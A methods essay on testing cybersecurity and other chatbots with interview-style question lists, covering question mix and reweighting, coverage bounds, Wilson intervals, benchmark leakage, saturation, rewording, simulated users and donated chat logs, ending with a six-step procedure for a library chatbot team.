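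Questions from real users can have the wrong mix too. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 judgments from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and models ranked differently on different types of prompt. The overall ranking may therefore be a poor guide for a town library, where few visitors write software. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which types of prompt matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

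The cybersecurity study by Patwardhan and colleagues offers a small worked example. One of its consistency measures, called Sequence Matcher, compares two answers and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much text they share in the same order. For two of the models, the averages were:

| Model | Information questions | Situation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10.22 | 12.31 |
| Cohere | 13.33 | 10.60 |

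If *s* is the share of questions that describe a situation, Gemini's overall average is 10.22 + 2.09*s* and Cohere's is 13.33 − 2.73*s*. Seven of the 40 questions, or 17.5%, described situations, so Cohere leads by 12.85 to 10.59. The two averages are equal when *s* is about 65%, and Gemini leads when *s* is higher. Almost all the questions in a test built from the Reddit requests for help would describe situations, so Gemini would lead on that test.

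The order also changes on Levenshtein distance, which is based on how many single-character edits turn one answer into the other. Gemini leads on this measure once situation questions make up more than about 27% of the set. Changing the mix can reverse the order of two models only if each does better on one type of question. On the study's other two measures, Gemini was ahead on both types, so no mix could have put Cohere first.

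This example is not a sound basis for choosing a chatbot, because Sequence Matcher measures repeated wording rather than quality, the models are old, and each situation average comes from only seven questions. Patwardhan and colleagues also call Gemini deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its average of about 10 seems inconsistent with that. They later name Bloom and OPT as the only fully consistent models, so calling Gemini deterministic was probably a mistake.

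An ordinary list of interview questions probably makes the score too high, because it is full of definitions and comparisons that chatbots can learn from textbooks. A list of hard questions could make the score too low. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 70% on HardML but might well have done better on a beginner's questions. If a list combines easy definitions with expert puzzles, it is unclear whether the score will be too high or too low.

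### Question types missing from the test

Weighting can't help with a type of question that the test leaves out, but a tester can still calculate the best and worst cases. Let *c* be the share of users' questions that belong to types in the test, and *a* the share of those that the chatbot answers well. In the worst case, it fails every question of the missing types, and in the best case it answers them all well:

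$$c\,a\;\le\;\text{score among users}\;\le\;c\,a+(1-c)$$

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions well when they belong to types the test covers, but 40% of users' questions belong to types the test lacks. If the chatbot answers none of that 40% well, it answers 54% of all users' questions well (0.6 × 0.9). If it answers all of them well, the figure is 94%. The 90% score alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate how often users get good answers.

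The range is always as wide as the missing share, so adding another thousand definition questions wouldn't narrow it. Even a few questions of the missing types would help, because the tester could then estimate how the chatbot does on them. An assumption can also narrow the range, but the narrower range is reliable only if the assumption is true. For example, assuming that the chatbot does no better on the missing types than on the others lowers the upper limit from 94% to 90%.

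The success rate on the covered question types has to reflect users' mix of those types. In the original library example, scams and definitions made up 50 of the visitors' 100 questions, and the chatbot answered 35 of those 50 well. The range for its overall success rate is therefore 35% to 85%, which includes the true figure of 55%. A careless tester might instead use the chatbot's success rate on those types in the interview list, where it answered 15 of 16 well, and get a range of 47% to 97%. If the chatbot could solve only 20% of the account problems, the true figure would be 45%, which is below that range.

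The limits also depend on how the questions are worded. If the 90% in the first example fell to 80% when users asked in their own words, the worst case would fall from 54% to 48%.

Comparing two chatbots is harder still. Suppose the test leaves out 40% of users' questions, and one chatbot answers 95% of the covered types well while the other answers 85%. The first could serve between 57% and 97% of users well, and the second between 51% and 91%. The second might be the better choice if it is much better at helping users recover accounts.

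### What the margin of error leaves out

Researchers often report a margin of error to show how much a score could vary by chance. If a chatbot answers 32 of 40 questions well, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{40}}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percentage points either way, so the range runs from 68% to 92%. A rival that scores 85% on the same test has answered only two more questions well.

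This formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If the chatbot gets all 40 questions right, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which takes little extra work to calculate. The Wilson interval is about 65% to 90% for 32 correct answers out of 40, and about 91% to 100% for a perfect score.

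The Wilson interval of 65% to 90% shows only how the score might have differed if the tester had picked another 40 questions at random from the same pool. It assumes that the original 40 were also picked at random, but the cybersecurity questions came from a single website's list. The interval is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot would score on other interview questions, and no evidence of how it would score on lay users' questions.

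With 4,000 questions of the same kind and the same score of 80%, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 points. In the library, the score could still be 40 points too high, and readers might trust it because the margin is narrow.

### Published answers in the training data

Interview preparation sites copy one another, so a chatbot's training text may contain the same question and sample answer many times. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, has a similar problem. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, identifies an educational website that had published many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The developers' automatic check for leaked questions missed some because the website had formatted them differently.

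Some recent models have memorized large parts of benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

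The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This method is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Leakage varied greatly between benchmarks, and three showed none in any model, but a tester can't assume that a model is free of it.

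It is usually hard to tell how much a leak raised a score, because nobody can test the same model without the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options. The correct option depended on an invented fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was nearly the same, 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks.

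Rewording interview questions, as Pricope did for HardML, may therefore give only partial protection. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that deleting the exact questions from training data can leave paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions that point to the same answer. The gains in Singh's experiment may not apply directly to interview questions. A leak might matter less because a model can work out many interview answers from general knowledge, or more because popular answers may appear in training data far more often than the 32 times Singh used.

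A memorized answer can be good enough for users. A parent who asks what a botnet is doesn't care whether the chatbot works out the definition or repeats one from an interview preparation site. Memorization becomes a problem when a reader takes the score as evidence of how the chatbot would handle a problem whose answer nobody has published, such as an unusual way of losing access to an account.

Leaks almost always raise the score. The exception is when a published answer is wrong, such as Edureka's on VPNs and VLANs, because a careful grader would take a mark off a chatbot that had learned it.

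### When every chatbot gets the textbook questions right

Textbook questions have become easy for strong models, with or without leaks. By August 2026, several had scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported an MMLU score. A test that nearly all the best models pass does little to distinguish them, though the developers may have had other reasons for leaving it out.

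*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains this with a simple model of a test question. A question separates strong models best when its difficulty is close to what they can do, because almost every model gets much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. "What is cryptography?" may once have separated good chatbots from bad ones, but it is unlikely to do so now.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in their scores. By this measure, 29 benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that they could barely distinguish the top models. Small tests were more likely to be saturated, which is a risk for a set of 40 questions. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

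Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news if models have mastered the task. If every chatbot can define a botnet, the parent can use any of them. But a test on which every chatbot scores close to 100% can hide large differences elsewhere. Suppose the library tries a second chatbot that matches the first on scams and definitions but solves 80% of account problems instead of 40%. Both would score 100% on a list of definitions, but the second would answer 75% of the visitors' questions well, compared with 55% for the first.

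When two chatbots give similar answers, chance can decide which one looks better. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts on LMArena that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two chatbots' replies often barely differed, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. A grader who has to choose between two correct definitions of a firewall may also choose arbitrarily.

Harder questions, like those in HardML, would bring back the differences but be even less like what lay users ask.

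### Reworded questions

Rewording a question tends to lower a chatbot's score. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. If the same is true of interview questions, wording matters more to someone who wants to know how many users will get a good answer than to someone choosing between two chatbots. Some models had probably seen the original questions in training, which may explain part of the drop.

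Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) wanted more variety than those tidy paraphrases offered. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, they had language models rewrite prompts in the style of 1,200 invented people, who differed in age, education, first language and interests. They also checked that each new version still contained the information needed to answer. Models did worse with most of these styles than with standard prompts, though some styles consistently led to good results. A language model imitating a teenager may not write much like a real one, so the size of the effect among real users is uncertain.

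*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares prompts from real users with the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. It finds that natural differences between the two are associated with worse performance. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the results of the experiments with rewritten prompts.

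The format of the answer can also matter. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared two ways of getting an answer to a multiple-choice question. In one, a program picked the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability. In the other, the model wrote an answer freely, as chatbots do for users. On the MMLU benchmark, the two methods led to the same option 84.5% of the time for one large Llama 2 chat model, but only 38.3% of the time for a smaller model, Vicuna. Newer models may be more consistent, but a test of written answers is still closer to what users will get.

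### When people put the test questions to a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured what happens when people ask a chatbot test questions in their own way. The researchers recruited people online to answer 396 MMLU questions on math, physics and moral judgments with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could write whatever they liked to the chatbot and earned ten cents per correct answer. The researchers also gave the models each question directly, 50 times, and compared the results.

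The models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points when the models could choose only an option letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when both answered freely on their own, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them. GPT-4o's users did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. Llama's users did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they sometimes spotted its mistakes.

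The conversations suggest why. People entered the question almost as written, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed.

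The chatbots were still useful. Some participants answered each question alone before using the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

The people and the models had the same questions, so the mix of questions can't explain the differences. The differences correspond to the second part of the formula, the error from wording, but they also reflect what people did with the answers, such as ignoring a correct one. The direction of the difference depended on the model, so a tester can't predict how a chatbot's users will do by subtracting ten points from its score.

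ChatBench doesn't show how large the gap would be for interview questions or for current chatbots, which may be better at asking for a missing number. Its participants also had an advantage over most lay users, because they could copy a complete question from the screen.

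## Checking a question set against real questions, and other ways to obtain them

Prakash and colleagues checked whether people ask the 900 security questions in their test. They used Google to search Reddit and Quora for each question, took up to 20 of the top results, and measured the cosine similarity between the users' questions and their own. More than 71% of the test questions had a match with a similarity of at least 0.75, and more than 22% had one of at least 0.9.

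This is good evidence that most of the test questions have real counterparts, but it doesn't show how many real questions the test covers. A test with the single question "What is phishing?" would pass the check while leaving out hacked accounts, lost phones and everything else people ask about.

The check also doesn't measure how often people ask each question, so every question in a test can have a match on Reddit even if the mix of topics is wrong. About half of the 900 questions were about authentication and only 9% were about scams, whereas scams made up 29% of the Reddit posts that Thomas and colleagues studied. The two studies used different categories, so these shares are only roughly comparable.

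Searching with the test questions also makes matches easier to find, because Google looks for the pages closest to each question and only one of the 20 results has to be close enough. If each result had a 6% chance of reaching 0.75, independently of the others, about 71% of the test questions would have at least one match (1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71). Real search results aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the study's figure, but it shows roughly how much 20 chances help.

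Interview questions could do well on the same check even if ordinary users don't ask them. Pricope took some questions from Quora and Romaniuk took some from Reddit, so a search of those sites might find the posts the questions came from. Even a separate post asking "What is the difference between IDS and IPS?" may come from a job candidate. A tester should read some of the matching posts to see who wrote them.

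Prakash and colleagues also tested whether users' wording would change the chatbot's answers. They collected 274 rephrasings of 16 questions from Google's search suggestions, kept the 42 they judged to be good paraphrases, and found that the answers mostly stayed similar in meaning. But keeping only good paraphrases removes those least like the original questions, and search suggestions rarely include the user's circumstances. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their questions might miss the language people use with chatbots.

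### Starting from real questions

To find out how much a test covers, a tester has to start with a sample of real questions and look for each one in the test. Starting with the test's questions instead can give a very different result. In the library example, 16 of the 20 interview questions (80%) are of a type that visitors ask, but only 50 of the visitors' 100 questions (50%) are of a type on the interview list.

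Two studies from one research group make such a check possible. For *Generating Effective Answers to People's Everyday Cybersecurity Questions*, Balaji, Duesterwald and colleagues wrote seven questions about problems that users often struggle with. They drew mainly on a popular set of training modules for company employees and deliberately used lay language. In one question, a friend has recommended a VPN for watching shows on Netflix, and the user asks what a VPN is and whether it is safe. These sound much more like lay users' questions than typical interview questions do.

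In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh later analyzed 1,045 security questions from 51 people. A language model drew up 25 topics from these questions and assigned each question to one of them or to "Other". The researchers then matched their seven earlier questions to the topics as generously as they could. The matching topics contained only 302 of the 1,045 questions, or 28.9%. Seven topics picked at random would have contained about 25% on average, so the researchers' choice of subjects was only slightly better than chance. Two questions on the same topic can also need different answers, so the seven questions probably covered less than 28.9%.

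The researchers also sorted the questions using a list of 48 cybersecurity threats from the software company Splunk. Of the 1,045 questions, 396 (37.9%) didn't fit any of the threats well enough. Interview questions, like Splunk's list, reflect what professionals consider important, so they may also miss some of what ordinary users ask about.

A program can find the closest test question for each real one, but a person should decide whether it counts as a match. A strict tester could use Kulkarni and colleagues' rule and accept a match only if a complete answer to the test question would also answer the real one. Few real questions would pass, because so many depend on personal details. A looser rule, which requires only that the two questions have the same type and topic, is good enough for reweighting. The two rules will give very different results, so the tester should report which one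 they used.

Even a small sample is useful. If the test covers 40 out of 100 randomly chosen real questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its coverage is about 31% to 50%. That range is wide, but it is enough to conclude that the test misses about half or more of what users ask.

### Reweighting the score

A tester who knows how common each type of question is among users can use post-stratification to correct for a different mix in the test. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes this as splitting a population into groups, estimating quality within each group, and averaging the estimates, weighted by the groups' true sizes. In a chatbot test, the groups are question types, and each question's weight is its type's share of users' questions divided by that type's share of test questions.

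Prakash and colleagues' results provide a real example. GPT's answers were fully accurate, thorough and relevant for about 44% of the questions about a particular product, platform or company, and for about 60% of the others. The first group made up 44% of the test. In the Reddit posts that Thomas and colleagues read closely, 57% involved a particular platform or tool. Using that share instead changes the overall score from

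$$0.44\times0.44+0.56\times0.60\approx0.53$$

to

$$0.57\times0.44+0.43\times0.60\approx0.51$$

The difference is only two percentage points, because the test's mix was already fairly close to that of the Reddit posts.

Reweighting changes the score more when the list is lopsided, as in the library example. That list has two questions about scams and 14 about definitions, while the visitors asked 30 about scams and 20 about definitions. Between these two types, scams should count for 60% of the score and definitions for 40%. The chatbot answered all the definition questions well but only one of the two scam questions, so its unweighted score is 15 out of 16, or 94%, and its reweighted score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 70%.

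The reweighted score happens to be exactly right for these visitors, but it depends heavily on the two scam questions. If the chatbot had answered both well, the score would have been 100%, and if it had failed both, 40%. Statisticians describe this problem with the effective sample size, which for weights *w* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Each scam question has a weight of 0.3 and each definition about 0.029, so the 16 questions are about as informative as five equally weighted ones (their effective sample size). Adding 20 more questions about scams would fix this, but the list would still have no questions about lost or hacked accounts.

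A tester can avoid choosing types by giving every question its own weight. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a method that weights programming prompts by how likely each one is in the old test and in the new set. The method can predict a model's score on the new set without running the model's code, but it too needs old prompts that resemble the new ones.

The right weights also depend on who the users are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish reweighted scores for a few typical settings along with the usual average. A cybersecurity test could have one score for a public library and another for a company's help desk.

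### Other sources of questions

The people or programs that produce the questions determine much of the bias:

| Who produces the questions | Main advantage | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who recall clients' questions | No private messages needed | Memory and rewording |
| People who use a chatbot during a study | Some questions come from real problems | Quotas and paid volunteers |
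| People who write prompts for a survey | A sample with known characteristics | The researcher chooses the topics |
| Benchmark writers, with questions matched to web queries | Answers already exist | Topics missing from the benchmarks |
| Language models that imitate users | Fast and cheap | Too polite and too helpful |
| Forum posters and chatbot users | Real messages | Who posts or agrees to share |

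### Professionals who recall clients' questions

Dieticians and bank help desk workers regularly hear lay people's questions. For *Comparison of Answers between ChatGPT and Human Dieticians to Common Nutrition Questions*, Kirk, van Eijnatten and Camps (2023) asked dieticians in the Netherlands which questions they heard most often. Seven dieticians supplied 20 questions. The researchers excluded 12 about specific medical conditions, which left eight from three dieticians.

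Each answer then went to 27 graders, who didn't know that a chatbot had written some of the answers. Nine experts judged whether it was scientifically correct, and 18 dieticians or nutritionists judged how easy it would be to understand and act on. ChatGPT's answers received clearly higher overall marks than the dieticians' answers on five of the eight questions, and the dieticians' answers did not do clearly better on any.

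The excluded questions make this result less reassuring. Someone with kidney disease may need dietary advice more than a healthy person does, and a wrong answer could do them more harm. When one dietician sent in a statement instead of a question, Kirk and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT unchanged, a practice other testers could copy.

Talay, Lagesen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o and 4o1 Preview as Dietary Support Tools*, objected that these questions were too simple, because seven of the eight were single sentences of ten words or fewer. They had three dietitians from an online weight-loss service write ten questions based on their experience with patients. These were 40 to 92 words long. Four other dietitians graded the answers, and neither ChatGPT model did significantly worse than the human dietitians on any question.

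Dietitians supplied the questions in both studies, but the questions in one were several times as long as those in the other. Question length must therefore depend partly on what the researchers asked for, so it's weak evidence of how patients write. Talay and colleagues also asked for five broad and five narrow questions, which the dietitians refined over three video meetings, so neither the mix nor the final wording came straight from patients.

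Experts sometimes write the questions themselves. For *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* (Karakış Akcan, Özlü Uçan and colleagues, 2026), a panel of five dental specialists wrote 288 questions about receding gums in 14 preset categories. They tried to reflect what patients ask but didn't collect any questions from patients. ChatGPT's accuracy averaged 3.55 out of 5, with category averages ranging from 3.23 on what happens without treatment to 4.67 on sources of information and the reliability of AI. The overall average therefore depends on how many questions the panel wrote in each category, as it does with interview questions.

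### People who ask questions during a study

Duesterwald and colleagues collected their questions by giving people a cybersecurity assistant to use on their own computers, a Chrome extension that sent questions to GPT-4. Participants had to use it on at least ten days in a two-week period and ask at least two questions each day. In the evening they rated the answers and reported whether they had followed the advice.

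Unlike a list of interview questions, this design can measure what people do with an answer. The researchers added an instruction to one group's questions, telling GPT-4 that the user was not an expert and asking it to explain the risks of ignoring its advice. Participants in that group said they had followed the advice in 51% of cases, compared with 40% in the other group.

The daily quota of two questions probably affected what participants asked, though. An icon stayed red or yellow until they met the quota, and reminders showed a sad face. Participants asked an average of 2.18 questions a day. Asked how often they would use the assistant in future, 34 of the 51 said a few times a month or a few times a year. At that rate, most of them would have taken months to ask the 20 questions they asked in the study.

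Interviews with ten participants support this. Six said they had asked some questions out of real need and probably made up others to meet the quota. Two already knew the answers to their questions, much as an interviewer would. Fifteen of the 51 participants had worked in or studied a computer-related field, so not all were lay users. A tester could reduce these problems by dropping the quota, running the study for longer and asking participants to mark the questions they really needed answered.

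### People who write prompts for a survey

A survey can reach people who would not install a browser extension. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year and the third asked how to invest their savings. The researchers kept 952 people's responses after removing those that were too vague or appeared to come from AI.

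The descriptions averaged 43 words and the requests for advice averaged 27. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount, although the instructions asked for any details that would help a chatbot give useful advice. People may include even fewer details when no one reminds them to.

The researchers compared the results with those from a prompt they wrote themselves, which gave full details of a person's finances and told the model to act as a professional adviser. They used GPT-5.2's advice to simulate people's finances over a lifetime. With the researchers' prompt, spending stayed steadier when income changed, and the model relied less on simple rules of thumb. A test using only this prompt would therefore have made the advice look better than what ordinary people would get.

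It also matters who writes the prompts. The model advised men to put a larger share of their savings in stocks than it advised women to. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or a similar label to prompts that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women had written, and the rest came from the label. A survey made up mostly of men would misrepresent the advice women get.

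The sample was close to the US population in age, gender and income, but it had too many unemployed people and too few people over 70 or on the lowest incomes. The researchers also chose the topics, explaining that fixed topics make the prompts easier to compare, while open-ended prompts would be closer to real use. A survey meant to find the users' mix of questions needs to leave the topic open, because asking everyone about investing can't show how many people would have asked about debt.

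### Benchmark questions matched to web queries

In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the topics real users ask about with the ready-made answers that benchmarks provide. They trained a language model to find about two million user queries in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They matched queries to the most similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks, including MMLU, and built a test of 4,000 questions and a harder version with 1,000.

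The harder test ranked models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.96. The full test's correlation was 0.93. In 2024 the tests were a cheap way to approximate a ranking based on users' votes. But Ni and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena's users ask more technical questions than web users in general.

Matching every query to its nearest benchmark question can hide missing topics. A query about being locked out of an email account would be matched to a question about the history of the postal service if that were the closest one. A tester with a list of interview questions could use the same method to see which ones users' questions most resemble, but should set a minimum similarity and count any user question that falls below it as uncovered.

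### Language models that imitate users

A language model can produce thousands of questions in an afternoon, or play the user in a whole conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The same chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

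Most of the simulated users were too easy to help. They tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The chatbot succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions. The people in the study were playing a part, so customers with real problems might be even less patient.

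Other studies found similar differences, though not on every measure. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that in a test of conversational search, a simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated and real users wrote messages of similar length, but 39.2% of the simulated messages included polite expressions such as "please", compared with 19.9% of the real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users make fewer grammatical errors than real users and are more easily satisfied.

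Telling a model to write more like a person helps only a little. *AutoSim* tried a short instruction, examples of real messages and repeated revisions of the prompt, but a program could still easily tell the simulated users from real ones. Only changing the model itself closed the gap. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their own findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The results in *Lost in Simulation* were slightly better, since asking simulated users to be less polite reduced some of their differences from real users.

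Generated questions can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a company's system for finding articles that answer users' questions. The system seemed to need a language model's help to find the right article for over 90% of generated queries, which were 10 to 20 words long. Real users' queries averaged seven words and were often just the key terms, and the system needed help with only 27.8% of them. A team that relied on the generated queries would have paid for many unnecessary calls to the model.

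Generated questions may also be too evenly spread. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with questions people wrote in a survey. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the survey questions but only 0.233 on the generated ones, because people often asked about the same few things. Nearly half of the survey questions also needed current information or a refusal, while the generated questions were all written from existing documents that answered them.

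Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for broad comparisons between chatbots, as long as researchers repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check whether the conclusions hold.

### Forums and chatbot logs

Forum posts and chatbot logs contain messages that people wrote for their own reasons, without a researcher's instructions, but these people are self-selected. Liu and colleagues, who used such logs in their climate comparison, warn that people who agree to share their conversations may be unusual and that English speakers dominate the data.

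Researchers have recently begun asking people to donate their full ChatGPT histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained theirs through the right of access in European data protection law. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It notes that people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini don't appear in the data. This group may well include many of the people with the least technical knowledge.

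Most people don't donate. In an earlier study that *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes, only 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) finished the study and shared their history. Those who do donate can differ from the rest. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who shared their conversations from Character.AI, a site for chatting with fictional characters, with participants who didn't. The donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and told them more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for anything they didn't measure. Someone whose partner had been reading their messages might be especially unwilling to share a conversation about it, so a test built from donated logs could leave out one of the most serious security problems.

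Protecting privacy can also remove useful information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 donated conversations in which software had replaced details such as names and places with general labels. If the software also removes the name of an email service, a chatbot can't give the right steps for recovering the user's account. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy either. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines private information that logs can reveal even after names are removed.

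A company that already runs a chatbot can use its own logs, but it should sample from all conversations instead of only those that users rated. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, people mostly leave ratings when something has gone wrong. In one deployment it cites, estimated quality was 34% from the raw ratings and 83% after correction.

### A procedure for a team with only interview questions

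Suppose the team behind the library's chatbot has nothing but a list of interview questions. It could turn the list into a better test in six steps:

1. Label each question's type and topic before testing the chatbot, so that the scores can't influence the labels. Two people should do this separately and discuss any disagreements. The categories should include things users need, such as help with a lost account, even if no interview question belongs there.

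2. Record where each question came from and how many copies it replaced. The sources can show which questions to keep. The seven situation questions in Patwardhan and colleagues' set, for example, are worth a second look because a university wrote them for ordinary computer users.

3. Drop questions that no lay user would ask and rewrite the rest in lay wording. A language model can write the first drafts. Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, had GPT-4 rewrite 129 search queries as different kinds of people might type them, then had people check a tenth of the results. "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" became a child's question about medicine that makes you "throw up". The new versions changed how search systems ranked against one another. The team should test the chatbot on both the old and new wording to see how much difference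 it makes. It should also check whether the rewriting failed more often on hard questions, as this would make the test too easy. Truong and colleagues corrected for that problem by reweighting their results by difficulty.

4. Collect about 200 real questions. Library visitors could agree to share theirs, with names removed but spelling mistakes left in. If the chatbot has no users yet, the team could ask people to write down the last computer problem they needed help with, or start with the questions from Duesterwald and colleagues' study, which are free to download. It should use half of the sample to improve the test and keep the other half to check coverage.

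5. Add questions for any type that is missing or rare in the test, then reweight the score to match the real sample. The new questions can come from the first half of that sample. Ten questions about lost accounts would give only a rough estimate of how well the chatbot handles them, but the original list gives none.

6. Report what the test still leaves out. The second half of the sample shows roughly how large the gap is, although it can miss rare problems. A type of question that never appears among 100 random ones could still make up about 3% of what users ask. If the team had no time to write account questions, its report might read: "The chatbot answered 70% of the questions about scams and definitions well, after weighting. These make up about half of what visitors ask. We did not test the other half, which is about lost and hacked accounts."
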